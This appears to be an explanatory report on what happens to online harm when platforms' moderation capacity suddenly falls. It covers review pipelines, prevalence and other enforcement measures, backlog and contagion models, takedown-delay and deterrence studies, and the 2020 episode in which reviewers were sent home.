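# What happens to online harm when safety oversight capacity suddenly drops

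## How platforms police content and how capacity and harm are measured

Content moderation means finding material that breaks an online platform's rules, or the law, and deciding what to do about it. At companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, or Google, which owns YouTube, trust and safety teams write the rules, enforce them and build the tools to enforce them. Most of the people who review individual posts work for outside contractors. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram had about 15,000 reviewers, YouTube and other Google products about 10,000, and Twitter about 1,500, according to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020). Software does a large and growing share of the work. By June 2026, AI did about half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

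A platform's oversight capacity is how much material its people and tools can check in a given time, at a given accuracy. This capacity has dropped within days or weeks several times. Platforms sent reviewers home at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in March 2020, Twitter laid off much of its workforce in late 2022, and gaps in EU law left companies without a legal basis for some of their scanning of private messages. More recently, Meta and TikTok have begun to replace reviewers with AI. It is hard to establish how much more harm reached users in each case, because of how posts are checked and what the published figures count. The same question matters for AI systems in use, whose operators also rely on human reviewers and monitoring software.

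### One post, from upload to appeal

YouTube starts scanning a video as soon as a user tries to publish it. One check is hash matching, in which software reduces the file to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of material already known to break the rules. A match can block the upload without human involvement. A new video of one teenager taunting another would have no match.

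Another program, a classifier, is trained on past decisions to estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the system may remove a post by itself if it is nearly certain, and places the post in a ranked list for people to review if it is less certain. Taunting is hard for a classifier to detect because friends use the same words as bullies. Suppose the video gets a middling score and goes live.

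Viewers may now report the video. YouTube removes or restricts a reported video only after a reviewer agrees that it breaks the rules, while Meta lets software settle some reports. Reports that need a person join a queue, which Meta orders by how severe the harm could be, how fast users are sharing the post and how likely it is to break a rule. Checking the items with the greatest expected harm first, when there are too many to check them all, is called triage. When items arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, a backlog forms, and people keep watching the video while it waits for review.

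The video eventually reaches a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass a difficult case to specialists. The reviewer may leave the video up, remove it or restrict it, for example with an age limit or a warning screen. On YouTube, a channel gets a warning for its first violation and a strike for the next, which stops it from posting for a week. YouTube removes a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. The uploader can appeal, and a person then reviews the decision and upholds or reverses it.

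Reviewers face so much content that they make many mistakes even in ordinary times. Barrett reports that users and software flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook alone in 2020. If people had checked every item, each of the 15,000 reviewers would have had to handle more than 200 a day, not counting Instagram posts and assuming no days off. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded that reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten.

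A wrong call can leave up content that breaks the rules (under-enforcement) or remove content that does not (over-enforcement). Platforms can trade one error for the other. If Facebook lowers the score at which its classifier removes a post, it will catch more bullying but also delete more harmless jokes. A loss of capacity can increase either error, depending on what happens to unchecked posts. If they stay up, the system fails open, and under-enforcement grows. If software removes or holds them, the system fails closed and blocks more posts that break no rule. When Facebook, YouTube and Twitter cut back human review in 2020, all three warned that their software would make more mistakes, and Barrett describes removing too much as the main danger.

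### What the software needs people for

Human reviewers contribute most visibly by judging cases that depend on context. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying and racial slurs as cases for human review. Bullying depends on the relationship between two people, and a slur can be an attack or a word that members of the targeted group use about themselves. *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum* (Gerrard, 2020) adds the problem of coded language. Platforms restrict searches for hashtags that promote anorexia, such as #proana, and users respond with variants such as #proanaaa. Somebody has to notice the new spelling before a filter can include it. Gerrard also doubted that AI alone could interpret the joking, pseudonymous posts in which many Instagram users talk about depression.

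Reviewers also help train the software, and Meta uses each of their decisions as training data. Rosen (2020), writing for Facebook in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explained that human review also improves the tools that find identical and near-identical copies of content involving suicide, self-injury and child exploitation. A platform that loses reviewers should therefore expect some of the damage to come late, because its software will still recognise older material for a while but do worse as users change what they post.

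People also check the software itself. Appeals expose wrongful removals, and audits of random samples expose errors nobody complained about. Even in the AI-run process that Meta is now building, experts set the policies, train the models, validate their performance and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. That work may take far fewer people than reviewing posts one at a time, but a company that decides layoffs by headcount could easily cut those people too.

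### Four ways to fall short

Capacity falls when people leave or cannot work, but it can also fall when a tool fails, even when staffing is unchanged. From October 2021, a fault in Facebook's ranking software promoted posts it should have pushed down, raising their views by up to 30%, as Smith (2022) reported in *‘Massive ranking failure’ meant Facebook showed users nudity, violence, and Russian misinformation*. The fault lasted six months, according to Carpenter (2022) in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*. Both accounts rest on an internal document obtained by the news site The Verge. Faults can also cause over-enforcement. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

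Sometimes a company has the staff and tools to police content but stops using them because the law that permitted their use lapses or management changes the policy. In January 2025 Meta announced it would allow more speech, and it stopped proactively searching for violations of all but its most serious rules.

In the remaining case, demand surges while staffing stays fixed. A war or a mass shooting can fill a platform with more violent footage than the usual number of reviewers can clear. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta attributed the rise to "real world events".

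These causes often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much harm each one did. In spring 2020, platforms lost reviewers just as record numbers of people turned to social media and, according to Gerrard, calls to mental health charities such as SANE and Anxiety UK rose by 200%.

### Why removals are a poor guide to harm

The figure that platforms have published most prominently is a measure of enforcement called actioned content, the number of items they removed, labelled or restricted. Meta's *Content actioned* gives the example of an attack in which spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. When Meta identifies the link and removes the posts, the count rises by 10 million, even though the company may be no better at finding spam and few users may have seen any of it. The count also omits posts that Meta blocks at creation and posts removed by disabling a whole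 account, so a platform that moves from deleting posts to disabling accounts will appear to be doing less.

Prevalence comes closer to harm. It is the estimated share of all views that were views of rule-breaking content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, set out the version that the image-sharing site Pinterest uses:

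$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Here $C_j$ is the number of views of item $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Each item is weighted by its views, so a post that nobody sees does not count. No company can label everything, so each labels a sample of viewed content. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.10% to 0.11% for July to September 2020, or 10 to 11 views per 10,000. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate.

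An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a platform gets 480 million views a month, and a rule-breaking post gets on average 10 views if the platform removes it and 200 if the platform misses it.

| Month | Rule-breaking posts | Removed | Missed | Views of rule-breaking posts | Prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 480,000 | 0.10% |
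| Reviewers leave | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,050,000 | 0.22% |
| Posts surge | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 1,720,000 | 0.36% |
| Fewer bad posts | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 240,000 | 0.05% |

The "removed" column alone is not enough to tell these months apart. When reviewers leave, removals fall by more than a third and harmful views more than double. During the surge, removals rise by half, which would look like an improvement, but harmful views more than triple. In the last row, removals fall again, this time because users are behaving better.

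Real figures have the same ambiguity. Facebook's actions against hate speech fell from 13.5 million to 10.6 million in the third quarter of 2022, and Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) attributed the fall to software that had become better at recognising jokes between friends. That may well be right, but a loss of capacity could have produced the same fall.

### Speed, detection and mistakes

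Platforms also often cite the proactive detection rate, which is the share of the content they acted on that they found before any user reported it. This rate is often very high, and Facebook's rate for hate speech had passed 97% by late 2021. But the rate leaves out content that the company never finds, and Facebook (2021) itself cautioned that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

The proactive rate can even rise because reviewers have left. Suppose a platform removes 900 posts that its software found and 100 that users reported, which gives a proactive rate of 90%. If most of the people who handle reports then leave, and the platform removes only 20 of 100 reported posts, the rate rises to 98% while the other 80 posts stay up.

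Response time, the delay between posting (or a report) and removal, has a similar gap. TikTok removed 94.4% of flagged content within 24 hours in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos*. Videos that TikTok never removed have no removal time, so the measure leaves them out. Response time also doesn't account for how many people saw a post before it was removed. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) judged a hateful post with a million views in 10 minutes far worse than one with 10 views in 30 minutes.

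The usual evidence of over-enforcement is appeals, in which users contest a decision, and reinstatements, in which the platform puts content back. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026 and reinstated 8.8 million, which is 4.8% of the total removed. TikTok (2026) has cited a reversal rate below 5% as evidence of its accuracy, but this rate can understate mistakes. Some people whose videos are wrongly removed never appeal, and if nobody is available to hear appeals, reinstatements fall while mistakes continue.

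Since late 2025, Meta has published a better measure, precision, which is the share of its actions that were correct. People estimate it by re-examining a sample of the content Meta acted on, whether or not anyone complained. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the error rate at about one removal in ten. The company also reported the same mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything users posted, a much lower rate because it is a share of all posts rather than of removals.

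### What prevalence leaves out

Prevalence is the best of these measures, but it has weaknesses. It counts a view of a beheading the same as a view of a mild insult, unless the platform reports them separately. A global average can also hide problems in a country where the platform has hardly any reviewers who speak the language. Outside experts asked for regional figures in 2019, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019).

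More seriously, measured prevalence depends on who labels the sample. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's measured prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on both its main platforms, and for bullying on Facebook. The company attributed this largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Measurements of rare harms are especially sensitive to labelling errors. Dobi and colleagues show that if the true prevalence is $\theta$, and a labeller correctly identifies a fraction $r$ of violations and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of innocent items, the measured prevalence is $r\theta + f(1-\theta)$. With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller who catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one innocent item in a thousand will report 0.19%, so a change of labeller could nearly double the figure even if nothing changed on the platform.

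User reports cannot reliably measure how much harmful content people see, because many people who see it never report it, and some sought it out. On Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

Prevalence also covers only what a platform's rules forbid. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not give a figure for misinformation as it can for bullying. Outsiders can try to measure it themselves. For Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, professional fact-checkers labelled exposure-weighted samples from six platforms. Such studies do not depend on a company's staffing, but they can reach only public posts.

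### When the measurement goes too

Reviewers who label the samples used to measure harm are part of the same workforce that polices the platform, so a shortage can leave a company unable to measure harm when it most needs to. In spring 2020, Facebook could not calculate prevalence for two categories, and for about four weeks YouTube had too few raters to review all its samples. Facebook could not always offer appeals either, and until 2022 it left many users' objections out of its appeal counts, as Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* documents. Once some reviewers had returned in September 2020, Facebook found that it had filed some suicide and self-injury content under violent and graphic content, and it had to revise its published counts.

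Replacing reviewers with AI can also make harm harder to measure. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, just as it was moving enforcement to more advanced AI. If similar models do both jobs, the kinds of abuse that enforcement misses may also be missing from the measurement. Pinterest, which also labels its samples with AI, guards against this by testing the labels against those of human specialists.

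Rule changes make the record just as hard to interpret, because they tend to coincide with cuts. After Meta's 2025 policy change, Facebook's removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Narrower rules, less searching for violations and less hateful content would each lower that number.

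Relaxing the rules can also distort prevalence. Suppose that in the month in the table when reviewers left, the platform also changed its rules so that half of the 10,000 bad posts became acceptable. Those 5,000 posts would all stay up and collect a million views, none of which would count toward prevalence. With the platform still missing half of the rest, measured prevalence would be 0.11%, almost the same as in the normal month, even though views of material that the old rules banned would have more than tripled. Whether harm also tripled depends on whether the old rules were right, which cannot be determined from enforcement statistics.

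## Models and experiments: how lost review capacity turns into harm

Company statistics are hard to interpret during a shortage of reviewers, so it helps to work out separately how a shortage would cause harm. Researchers have modelled how posts spread while they wait for review, and how a platform should choose what its remaining reviewers check. One quasi-experimental study of Facebook measured whether users break more rules when the platform leaves a bad comment up.

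### A ten-day shortage

Suppose software and users flag 10,000 items an hour and a platform's reviewers can check 11,000. Then many reviewers become unable to work, and capacity falls to 6,000 an hour for ten days. The backlog grows by 4,000 items an hour and reaches 960,000 by the end of the ten days. When capacity returns to 11,000, new items take up 10,000 of it, so reviewers can check only 1,000 old items an hour. They need 960 hours, or 40 days, to catch up.

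If $\lambda$ is the number of items arriving per hour, $c$ the reduced capacity, $C$ the normal capacity and $T$ the length of the shortage, then

$$\text{recovery time} = T \times \frac{\lambda - c}{C - \lambda}$$

The recovery time depends heavily on $C - \lambda$, the spare capacity in normal times. The same backlog would take about 13 days to clear if spare capacity were 3,000 items an hour instead of 1,000, and it would never clear if there were no spare capacity.

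This calculation assumes that items arrive at a steady rate and each take the same time to check. A surge in posts during the shortage, as in spring 2020, would make the backlog grow faster.

### What a late review is worth

The size of a backlog is a poor guide to the harm it causes, because most engagement with posts happens early. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied Facebook around the attack on the U.S. Capitol in January 2021. They found that 90% of engagement with posts came in the first 30 hours. Facebook began removing older content nearly a week after the attack, and these removals disrupted less than 1% of predicted future engagement.

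Suppose engagement with the flagged posts in the example fades at the same pace, and reviewers always take the oldest posts first. A post that arrives one day into the shortage has 96,000 others ahead of it and waits 16 hours. The wait exceeds 30 hours by the end of the second day and peaks at four days. After all the reviewers return, it stays above 30 hours for another 26 days. So for about five weeks, reviewers would work at full speed on posts that had already received at least 90% of their engagement.

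If reviewers took the newest posts first, they could promptly check 6,000 of every 10,000 during the shortage and every new post once it ended. The 960,000 old posts would wait, but most would be getting little attention by then. Triage improves on this by choosing the 6,000 posts expected to do the most harm.

Some old posts are still worth reviewing. An intimate image or a person's home address can do harm for as long as people can find it, even if it gets little engagement. A platform that abandons its backlog therefore needs a way to identify these posts.

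### How far a post spreads before removal

A harmful post can also prompt other harmful posts, which prompt more. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models this with a self-exciting point process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. In the model, a post's potential harm is the number of harmful "offspring" it generates, and its half-life is the time by which half of those offspring have appeared.

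A simple version of such a model shows why both matter. Suppose a post directly prompts $n$ others on average, and each of those prompts $n$ more. If $n$ is below 1, the chain dies out after a total of $n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = n/(1-n)$ further posts. Now suppose moderators remove every post in the chain after a delay $\Delta$. If a post's influence fades exponentially with half-life $h$, each post has time to prompt only

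$$n_\Delta = n\left(1 - 2^{-\Delta/h}\right)$$

others. The share of further posts that moderation prevents is then

$$\chi = 1 - \frac{n_\Delta/(1-n_\Delta)}{n/(1-n)}$$

| Removal after | Prevented if n = 0.3 | Prevented if n = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 half-life | 59% | 91% |
| 2 half-lives | 32% | 77% |
| 4 half-lives | 9% | 40% |

Late removal prevents more harm when it targets the most contagious posts, because it also prevents the later generations of posts they would trigger. Schneider and Rizoiu's results show the same pattern. *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content* (Rizoiu and Schneider, 2023), a plain-language summary, reports that removal after 24 hours could still cut harmful offspring by up to 50%, although faster removal is always better.

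The figures in the table depend on how attention fades. If posts keep drawing reactions long after their half-life, late removal is worth more than the table suggests. The calculation also assumes that moderators find every post in the chain, and a platform that has lost reviewers will miss some completely.

In a model of election misinformation, the benefit of removing posts depended on how quickly the platform acted and how many false stories it caught. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated a platform that removes all content matching search terms for a false story about the 2020 US election. If the platform acted within 30 minutes, the total number of posts on the topic fell by 93.8%. If it acted after four hours, the number fell by 55.6%. These figures assume that the platform can identify the story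 and check the facts in that time, and the benefit is much smaller if it acts on only a fraction of such stories. A shortage of reviewers would probably delay action on some stories and prevent it on others.

### Measured delays

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file records of their moderation decisions in a public database. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used about 513,000 records from 2024 in which five platforms gave illegality as the reason for acting. They measured the time from posting to removal and fitted a curve to these delays. The mean delay was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

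They then simulated what such delays do on a network of 10,006 accounts, built from real Twitter follower links. In each time step, users post new messages or reshare what they find in their feeds, with a preference for recent, popular and appealing messages. An illegal message survives to time $t$ with probability

$$P(t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the mean delay. To produce this curve, the simulation removes each surviving illegal message with probability $1 - e^{-1/\tau}$ at every step. For each setting, the researchers compared 70 runs with removal against 70 without.

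Removal cut users' exposure to illegal content by about 95% or more when the mean delay was under nine hours. With a mean delay of one day, it cut both views of illegal content and the number of users who saw any by only about 60%. Lengthening the delay from nine hours to a day therefore raised exposure roughly eightfold, from about 5% to about 40% of its level without removal. Beyond 46 days, removal had almost no effect on the share of illegal content in users' feeds.

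If this is right, a shortage of review capacity would reduce protection most on platforms that normally remove content quickly. Adding four days to removal would undo much of the protection on a platform that normally takes hours, but would change little on one that takes a month.

The averages need some care, though, because about 92% of the YouTube records concern copyright. The mean delay for those records was 276 days, compared with 12 days for hate speech on the same platform. The database also leaves out illegal content that no platform found, and Truong and colleagues note that their fitted curve understates the longest delays. They excluded X, formerly Twitter, because its records looked suspicious.

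These delays are also counted from the moment of posting. Most platforms report a median reaction time of less than 24 hours after being notified, so much of the delay probably comes before anybody flags the content. Losing reviewers mainly lengthens the time after a flag, while a failure of detection software lengthens the time before it, which on these figures is often the larger part of the delay.

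The simulation treats illegal content as being as appealing as legal content because data is lacking. This may understate the appeal of pirated films and overstate that of child abuse images, which few people would reshare. The simulation also leaves out posts that a platform recommends from accounts a user doesn't follow. If recommendations spread illegal content quickly, delay could cause more harm than the model predicts.

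### When to stop sending posts to reviewers

Triage determines which post a reviewer sees next, but a platform must also decide which posts enter the queue. A common method sends reviewers only the posts whose classifier scores fall between two fixed thresholds. If half the reviewers leave, the same number of posts still qualify for review, so the queue grows.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, designed a rule that accounts for the length of the queue. In their model, the software has data only on a post's type, meaning features such as whether it contains a sensitive word. It leaves the post up or removes it based on the average harm of posts of that type. Reviewers can see how harmful the individual post is and reverse the software's decision if it was wrong.

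Let $r_k$ be the expected cost per hour of the software's mistakes on posts of type $k$, and $\ell_k$ the number of hours for which such a post matters. A post that never gets a review then has an expected cost of $r_k\ell_k$. The software sends it to reviewers only if

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \geq Q_k$$

where $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the platform cares about avoiding mistakes compared with keeping the queue short.

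When reviewers leave, the number of type-$k$ posts waiting for review, $Q_k$, grows, and the rule automatically becomes stricter about sending more. With one simulation's settings, the software would send a borderline type of post to reviewers while up to five such posts were waiting, but a usually harmless type only while at most one was waiting. The software's decision stands for every post it doesn't send, so the system fails open for usually harmless types, leaving the posts up, and fails closed for usually harmful types, removing them.

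Lykouris and Weng also prove that two simpler policies can do badly. If one post arrives every hour and the only reviewer needs two hours on average to check each one, an ideal system would review half the posts immediately and accept the software's mistakes on the rest. If the platform sends no posts to the reviewer, its losses are twice the ideal system's. If it sends every post, the reviewer works constantly, but the queue grows until posts no longer matter by the time they are reviewed. Over a long enough period, the losses are then at least a third higher than the ideal system's.

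One simulation resembled a repeated staff shortage, cycling between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. The queue-based rule stayed close to the ideal benchmark throughout. Policies that ignored how many posts were waiting did much worse, including one that adjusted to the number of reviewers on duty.

When a platform saves its reviewers for the most valuable cases, its software can't learn about the posts they never see, because it learns from their decisions. In a second simulation, 95% of videos were harmful, but the software had no examples of them to learn from. Text posts always had the longer queue, so reviewers never got to a video, and the software left every video up. The problem was fixed by reserving one priority place in the queue for a post whose type the software was unsure about. The equivalent for a real platform would be to keep some reviewers on unfamiliar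 material even during a severe shortage.

The mathematics holds only if reviewers never make mistakes, each post's harm stays constant for a known length of time, and the types of abuse don't change. The last assumption is doubtful when users invent new spellings to get around filters. If a familiar type of abuse became more harmful, the software could keep using an old average, and the rule would send too few posts of that type to reviewers.

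### How much hate speech could reviewers stop?

The harm from losing reviewers depends on how much harm they were preventing. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Twitter shortly before Elon Musk bought the company. The researchers started with all 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022, which another team had collected about ten minutes after posting. From these, they drew samples totaling 540,000 original tweets, covering eight languages and four countries. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

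About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20% were gone, but the data don't distinguish between tweets deleted by Twitter and those deleted by the users who posted them. Hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, and the true difference could be zero. Scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The team found no sign that Twitter gave priority to violent hate speech or to hateful tweets with more engagement.

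The sample is missing any tweets that Twitter removed in the first ten minutes, although searches for severe hate speech suggested there were few. The five months include the change of owner, but Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the earlier management, whose moderation team stayed in place for about the first month. If they are right, Twitter was preventing little hate speech even before the layoffs, so the layoffs could remove less protection against it than Twitter's published rules implied.

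The team then asked whether more reviewers could have done better. Software alone, including GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested, couldn't reliably tell hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, though OpenAI has since released stronger models. But the best conventional classifiers ranked tweets well enough that reviewers could concentrate on the highest-scoring 3.2%, which contained about half of all hateful tweets.

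In the simulation, $M$ reviewers each check $r$ tweets an hour for $h$ hours a day, and $k$ reviewers look at each tweet. If $V$ tweets arrive per day, the share that gets a review is

$$p = \frac{M\,r\,h}{k\,V}$$

If each reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three reviewers check every tweet, each reviewer adds capacity for about 267 tweets a day. Software ranks the tweets by $\hat{h}_i \log(1+e_i)$, where $\hat{h}_i$ is the predicted hatefulness of tweet $i$ and $e_i$ is its engagement in the first ten minutes. Reviewers check the top share $p$ of the ranked tweets.

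With the staffing the company reported in 2023, this system would have prevented about 25% of exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. It would have reduced exposure meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. The next table gives the staffing needed to prevent 80% of exposure in all eight languages.

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per reviewer per hour | Reviewers needed | Annual wages as share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
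| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% |

Even the lowest of these staffing levels is more than twice the 1,500 reviewers Twitter had for all kinds of content in 2020. Tonneau and colleagues still call the cost feasible and compare it with the largest fines regulators can impose. At the most cautious settings, preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost 1.3% of revenue, against a maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act. For German, it would cost about $21 million, against a maximum of €50 million under the German law then in force. Covering all eight languages is less clearly affordable, because the cost of 7.9% of revenue isn't significantly below the British maximum and exceeds the 6% maximum under the Digital Services Act. The estimates leave out management, training and equipment.

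Triage keeps the cost down because a small share of hateful tweets gets most of the engagement. Two-thirds of hateful tweets received no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of it. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets would cost about twice as much as preventing 80% of exposure.

The same ranking would reduce the harm from a cut in staff. If reviewers work down a ranked list, a smaller team would skip the lowest-ranked tweets, so losing a tenth of the reviewers should reduce the exposure they prevent by less than a tenth. This works only where the software ranks well. It ranked poorly in Turkish and Arabic, so cutting reviewers for those languages would leave more of the important cases unchecked.

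These results probably overstate what a given number of reviewers can do. The simulation has no queue, and every hateful tweet that reviewers check is removed in time. It also measures prevented exposure by engagement in the first ten minutes, which would happen before any review. The 80% figure therefore holds only if early engagement predicts later engagement and reviewers act quickly. A backlog of a day or more would eliminate much of the benefit, as the models of delay show.

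On the other hand, platforms usually require fewer than three reviews per tweet, so the largest staffing figures are too high. The 25% estimate is even rougher, because it uses staff numbers from after the layoffs and assumes that 31% of reviewers' effort went to hate speech, based on hate speech's share of manual decisions in 2024.

### Deterrence

The models so far treat users' behaviour as fixed, but people may break the rules more often when nothing happens to those who do. Comparing people whose comments get deleted with people whose comments don't can't settle this, because the two groups differ in many other ways. A randomised experiment would require a platform to leave up harmful comments on purpose.

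*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses score thresholds in Facebook's software to estimate the effects of moderation. A classifier scores each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from the default view. Above a higher one, it deletes the comment and warns the author. Comments just below and just above the higher threshold are almost the same, so which of them Facebook deletes is close to random.

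The threshold doesn't decide every case. Users can report a comment that scores too low for automatic deletion, and other systems can spare one that scores above the threshold. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later rule-breaking at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion:

$$\text{effect of deletion} = \frac{\text{jump in later rule-breaking}}{\text{jump in probability of deletion}}$$

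This method, a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, estimates the effect for comments whose handling depended on the threshold. The data covered 412 million English-language comments by US adults from June to August 2022.

In threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion led to about 0.95 fewer rule-breaking comments afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.6). Similar threads just below the threshold went on to have about 1.5. Most of the effect remained when the researchers left out the original author's comments, which suggests that other people were also less likely to join in. Part of the reason was that these threads had about 13 fewer comments of any kind. In longer threads there was no clear effect.

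Deletion also changed how commenters behaved elsewhere on Facebook. In the following week, first-time offenders had about 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than people just below the threshold, who averaged 0.23. The effect on rule-breaking lasted at least four weeks, while their overall activity largely recovered. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, reacted similarly. Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on the commenter or the thread.

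Truong and colleagues suggest reducing the visibility of doubtful posts until somebody has time to assess them. On a platform short of reviewers, this would limit how many people see the posts, but judging by the Facebook evidence, it might do little to discourage the people who wrote them from posting more.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could measure effects only at the thresholds Facebook had chosen, and only for one kind of violation. Comments just below the deletion threshold were often hidden, so they compared deletion with hiding, and the effect of deletion may be larger when compared with doing nothing. They also studied immediate deletion by software, which can continue when reviewers are absent. A reviewer who deletes a comment three days late may still deter its author, but the conversation will usually have ended by then.

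More importantly, the study compares single comments made while users still expected Facebook to enforce its rules. If everyone learned that enforcement had collapsed, behaviour could change much more, and no comparison around a threshold would detect it.

A small change in behaviour could greatly prolong a backlog. Suppose that in the ten-day example, weaker deterrence raises the number of flagged items by 5%, to 10,500 an hour, and the rate stays there. The backlog then reaches 1,080,000 items instead of 960,000, and spare capacity after the shortage is only 500 items an hour. Clearing the backlog takes 90 days instead of 40.

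## Company records from 2020, when moderators were sent home

The models above change only the number of reviewers. In mid-March 2020, that number fell within days at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, but lockdowns also changed how much people used the platforms and what they posted, and the companies changed their software to cope. The episode still has an advantage over most staff cuts, because the reviewers left for a reason unrelated to conditions on the platforms. Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*, written in the first weeks, called it a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changes one condition and so lets researchers estimate its effect.

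### Why reviewers could not simply work from home

Facebook's reviewers worked in contractors' offices designed for the job. On a press call on 18 March, Mark Zuckerberg described the difficulties of sending them home (transcript in Facebook, 2020). The company didn't employ the reviewers directly, so it had to negotiate with the contractors. Its biggest concern was the reviewers' mental health. In the office, people who spent their shifts on suicide and self-injury posts got mental health support, resilience training and compulsory breaks, and Facebook doubted that it could enforce any of this in their homes. Gerrard notes that in May 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to current and former moderators over mental health problems they had developed on the job.

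Privacy was another obstacle to reviewing content from home. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Marketplace that the technical protections against reviewers browsing people's information were extremely difficult or impossible to reproduce at home. Companies therefore had to loosen the protections or leave their reviewers idle. Lawfare adds that some reviewers lacked the right equipment, and that children at home might see the screen.

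Facebook kept paying the contractors in full, including those who couldn't do their normal work. It moved the review of content involving suicide and self-injury, child exploitation and terrorism to full-time employees, and assigned more people to that work. Zuckerberg worried that isolation would lead to more depression, and he acknowledged that the change would leave less effort for reviewing other kinds of content.

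Capacity came back gradually. By 12 May, when Facebook (2020) held another press call, most of its reviewers could work from home, and some had volunteered to return to the office. The company still wasn't reading every user report, and it showed a notice saying so to people who tried to file one. Its figures for April to June therefore cover both the worst weeks and part of the recovery, while those for January to March include only about two weeks of the shortage.

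### YouTube chose to remove too much

YouTube's software normally flags videos for people to review, and each quarter reviewers clear millions of them. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) describes two options the company saw when it had far fewer reviewers. It could limit the software to flagging only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep decisions accurate but leave more rule-breaking videos up. Or it could let the software remove videos without human review, knowing that some of them would not break any rules.

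Suppose the software flags 10 million videos in a quarter, 6 million of which break the rules, and reviewers can check only half of the flagged videos. If YouTube fails open, leaving the unchecked videos up, it removes 3 million that break the rules and misses another 3 million. If it fails closed, removing everything the software flags, it takes down all 6 million that break the rules and 4 million that don't.

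YouTube chose to rely on the software, most heavily for violent extremism and child safety, where it knowingly accepted lower accuracy. According to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, the company had until then said that it removed suspected terrorist videos only after a person had checked them. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 in the first quarter to 921,000 in the second. Child safety was the largest category, with 3.8 million videos removed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. Some of these were dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

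YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, more than in any earlier quarter. That was roughly double the previous quarter's total, which Human Rights Watch gives as 6.1 million and TheWrap as 5.6 million.

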